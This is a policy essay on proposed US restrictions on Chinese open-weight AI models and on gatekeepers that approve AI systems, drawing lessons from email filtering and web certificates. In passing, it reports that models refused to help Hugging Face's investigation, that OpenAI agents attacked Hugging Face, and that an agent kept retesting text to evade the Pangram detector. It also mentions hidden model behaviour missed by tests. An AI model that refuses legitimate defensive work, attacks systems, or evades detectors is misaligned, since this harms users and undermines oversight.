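In November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months on it, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract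 work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, recording which models a product contains, and building an American open-weight alternative.

The best evidence that a ban would remove cheap competitors comes from the report itself, which finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Companies that lost access to Chinese models would have to pay more or accept a worse model, at least for a while, and many would presumably turn to closed American models.

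The sums can be large even for routine work. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on customised Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Suppose the open model costs one cent per interaction and a closed replacement costs five. Switching would cost about $1.2 million more a year, most of which would go to the closed model's seller.

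American developers have also helped make the case against their competitors. The committees say they consulted frontier AI developers. An earlier House report on DeepSeek cited testimony from OpenAI, as Gizmodo noted in 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had bypassed safeguards to collect output from OpenAI's models. The allegation may be correct, and OpenAI was in the best position to notice, but a committee should look for other evidence before acting on a rival's complaint.

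The committees answer the charge of protectionism by saying that China is the one trying to entrench its companies. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also say that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support, that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. They compare this to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace.

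Open weights fit this comparison imperfectly. A model on an American company's own servers keeps working if Beijing stops publishing new ones, and it doesn't have to send data to China. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny. A company that has built its products around Qwen could still become dependent on it, and may find later versions expensive or unavailable. Hidden behaviour is also a worry wherever the model runs, because training can make a model act differently in rare circumstances that ordinary tests miss.

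These worries justify different responses. A buyer who fears data leaks can run the model locally, and one who fears price rises can keep a second model ready. Only the fear of hidden behaviour is a reason to avoid the weights themselves, and that danger is most serious in places such as power grids. The recommended ban on using these models in sensitive functions fits the danger better than the ban on using them in federal contract work, which could cover a contractor's routine customer emails. The contract ban could also reach well beyond federal contracts, because contractors may find it simpler to drop a model everywhere than to keep it out of their government work.

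Other proposals leave cheaper options open. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to MeriTalk, the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek but allow exceptions.

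A ban by origin is hard to apply to open weights because, as the committees acknowledge, someone can download a model, adapt it and rename it. Comparing weights can reveal which model it came from, but a small firm that bought a product built on it may have no access to the weights. The small firm would have to trust its supplier, while a large firm could demand proof.

### Who can defend themselves

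Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after approved models refused to help with its investigation. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have taken away the tool that worked, and that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it is useful for defence in a particular situation. Sherman does not deny that Chinese models can contain planted flaws or that China's government uses AI in ways that threaten American security.

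One case cannot show how often this happens. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice. A small business would more likely call a security company, which could have arranged access to restricted models in advance.

The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that the newest model from Z.ai, which the report calls Zhipu, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. During those months, the organisations with access could use it to find and fix flaws before most attackers had anything comparable. The report also describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October,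 in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

Restricting access to a model helps the defenders who have access, and helps others when the fixes reach them. It does not help defenders without access who run their own unusual software, because nobody else is looking for its flaws. Once an open model is equally capable, the restriction mainly affects law-abiding defenders who need the closed model, since attackers can use the open one.

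Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, says this would slow the AI race. It would end any advantage from holding a key or an account list, and a victim like Hugging Face could download the best public model. But attackers could download it on the same day, so defenders would lose the months of preparation that restricted release gives them. Companies might also keep their best models for internal use, which the proposal would allow.

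A more modest answer is to give verified defenders access by default, including small ones and those outside the United States. The provider would have to publish how long verification takes and how many applicants it rejects. The restriction would be protecting the wrong people if large companies got access in a day while small hospitals waited three months.

### What happened with email

Email is a precedent for a few companies deciding who is trustworthy. Anyone can set up a mail server, but Google, Microsoft and other large receivers decide whether its messages reach their users' inboxes. Their filters check whether the sender has proved its identity, what its internet address has sent in the past and how often recipients complain.

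*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) measured which companies handle email for large samples of internet domains and found that a handful of providers had a dominant and growing role between 2017 and 2021. The study cannot show how much of this concentration is due to filtering, because many organisations outsource their email simply to avoid running a server.

One plausible way filters hurt small senders is by blocking addresses they share with other users. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public lists of suspect internet addresses. More than half the lists included addresses that several users shared or that passed from one user to another. A single listing could affect as many as 78 innocent users, and some lasted up to 44 days.

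Small senders also lack history. Google tells senders to keep complaints below 0.3% of messages. A sender of 100,000 messages can receive about 300 complaints before reaching that limit, while one complaint puts a sender of 200 messages at 0.5%. Filters can allow for small samples, but then they have to rely on how new senders behave in general, and many new senders are spammers.

A new AI agent would face the same difficulty. Suppose a website admits an operator only once it is 95% confident that the operator misbehaves in fewer than 1% of requests. An operator with a perfect record would need about 300 requests to meet that standard, because one that misbehaved 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of making 300 requests without an incident. A large company can make that many requests in minutes, but a newcomer that the website blocks from the start can never make them unless the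 website gives unknown operators a small trial allowance.

Small senders also benefit from spam filters, since inboxes would be close to useless without them. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo published stricter rules for bulk senders, which took effect in 2024. Google's rules apply in full only to those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. A small operator can deal with a published rule that has a size threshold more easily than with an unexplained refusal.

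### What happened with web certificates

A web certificate confirms that a website controls its address and lets the browser set up an encrypted connection. Organisations called *certificate authorities* issue these certificates, but Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities their software trusts. *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2013) found that three organisations controlled 75% of all trusted certificates.

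Let's Encrypt, a non-profit newcomer, then changed the market by offering free, automatic certificates from late 2015. By January 2019 it had issued more than 538 million and had more valid certificates than all other trusted authorities combined, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) in *Let's Encrypt*. The market was still concentrated, but small websites no longer had to pay for approval.

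Let's Encrypt depended on established companies to get started. Older devices did not recognise it, so an existing authority, IdenTrust, vouched for its certificates. It took until 2018 for all the major software makers to trust Let's Encrypt directly. If IdenTrust had refused to help, Let's Encrypt would have had to find another authority or wait years for older devices to drop out of use. It also relied on donations from large technology companies.

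The browser makers have also removed powerful authorities for misconduct. Google and Mozilla withdrew trust from the Chinese authority CNNIC in 2015. They also withdrew it from the American company Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, in stages that ended in 2018. Public logs of certificates let outsiders find mistakes. Conflicts of interest remain, since Google runs a certificate authority and also decides which of its competitors Chrome will trust.

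The comparison with AI fails because an AI gatekeeper would have to check something much harder. Software can confirm in seconds that someone controls a web address, so Let's Encrypt can do it for free. Nobody can check so cheaply that an AI system is safe, and the owner of an open-weight model can change it after the check. A certificate also doesn't show that a website is honest, and many fraudulent sites have valid ones. The success of Let's Encrypt therefore suggests that signed identities for AI agents could become cheap and open to everyone, but not that approval of a model's behaviour could.

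Email filters judge behaviour, but their users constantly correct them, and AI monitors seldom get such corrections. Withdrawing approval from an AI model can also do more damage than blocking a message or a sender, because it affects everyone who uses the model.

### Ways to limit the gatekeepers' power

Several safeguards could reduce these dangers, and parts of most of them already exist.

| Safeguard | In use now | Missing |
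|---|---|---|
| Judge conduct instead of origin | Websites that block agents for what they do | Comparable tests for domestic and foreign models |
| Public or independent detectors | Open classifiers; limited outside access to some watermark detectors | An independent body that can test every provider's mark |
| Open standards | Signed metadata; draft standards for signing agents' requests | Shared watermark detection, due in Europe in February 2027 |
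| Published error rates | Some companies' figures and outsiders' tests | Rates by size of operator |
| Free compliance tools | Google's open-source text watermark | Free safety tests for small developers |
| Appeals | Courts and some institutions | A routine appeal for blocked operators |
| Expiry dates | Web certificates and signed requests | Limits on approvals and blocks of AI systems |

Judging systems by their conduct would have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which a rule based on origin would have missed. The conduct judged must include what companies do in private. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. But conduct can be seen only after a system has acted, so this approach cannot replace testing for the most dangerous abilities before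 release.

Independent testing would make both kinds of judgment more credible. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that developers currently test their own models or choose who does. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would not depend on the companies they test for their next contracts. Such a body could also hold copies of watermark keys, although a single store of every provider's keys would attract thieves and forgers.

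Public detectors involve a similar trade-off. Anyone accused of using an unapproved model could check the result, but someone trying to evade detection could keep testing text until it passed, as the AI agent did with Pangram. Limiting how many tests each user can run would slow repeated attempts and preserve most of the benefit for the accused.

Open standards prevent a company from charging for access to the format, but the companies that write a standard can still design it to favor themselves. If it required special hardware or a costly yearly audit, small operators would be unable to follow it. Free tools address this problem. Watermarking and signing need only software, but a proper safety test needs expensive computing and skilled people, so someone would have to fund free tests.

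Expiry dates on blocks protect wrongly blocked operators, but expiry dates on approvals can hurt approved ones. When an approval lapses, its holder must pay for another review, which favours large companies. Web certificates avoid this problem because renewal is free and automatic. A sensible rule for AI would require a new review only after an approved system changes significantly or new evidence of danger appears.

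### How to tell whether entrenchment is happening

Market share, the obvious measure, does not currently suggest that closed American companies have shut out cheap competitors. The News, citing a US congressional advisory body, reported that Chinese models lead worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. These rankings exclude most use of closed models through their makers' own products, so they reflect competition among cheap models more than the whole market.

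A falling share after a new rule would not be proof either, since the products might simply have got worse. Researchers should compare the affected customers with similar ones that the rule did not cover. Suppose small developers' share of AI spending fell from 30% to 18% among federal contractors, and from 30% to 26% among comparable firms without federal contracts. The estimated effect is

(18 − 30) − (26 − 30) = −8 percentage points

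This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would also understate the effect if firms without federal contracts dropped the models too.

Entry of new developers is a better early warning of entrenchment than market share, which doesn't reflect developers that never start. Regulators could count how many new developers release a model each year, how many apply for approval, and how long each application takes. If small developers' applications took much longer than large developers' for models of similar risk, that would be evidence of entrenchment even if all of them were eventually approved.

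Outsiders can measure blocking rates without the gatekeeper's help. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened about 100 email accounts and signed up for messages from candidates of both parties. Gmail sent more of the Republicans' mail to spam, while Outlook and Yahoo sent more of the Democrats'. A similar audit could run the same harmless agent under the names of large and small operators. If a gatekeeper blocked 2 of 1,000 requests from the large operators and 20 of 1,000 from the small ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the agent's behaviour would not explain it because the agent was the same.
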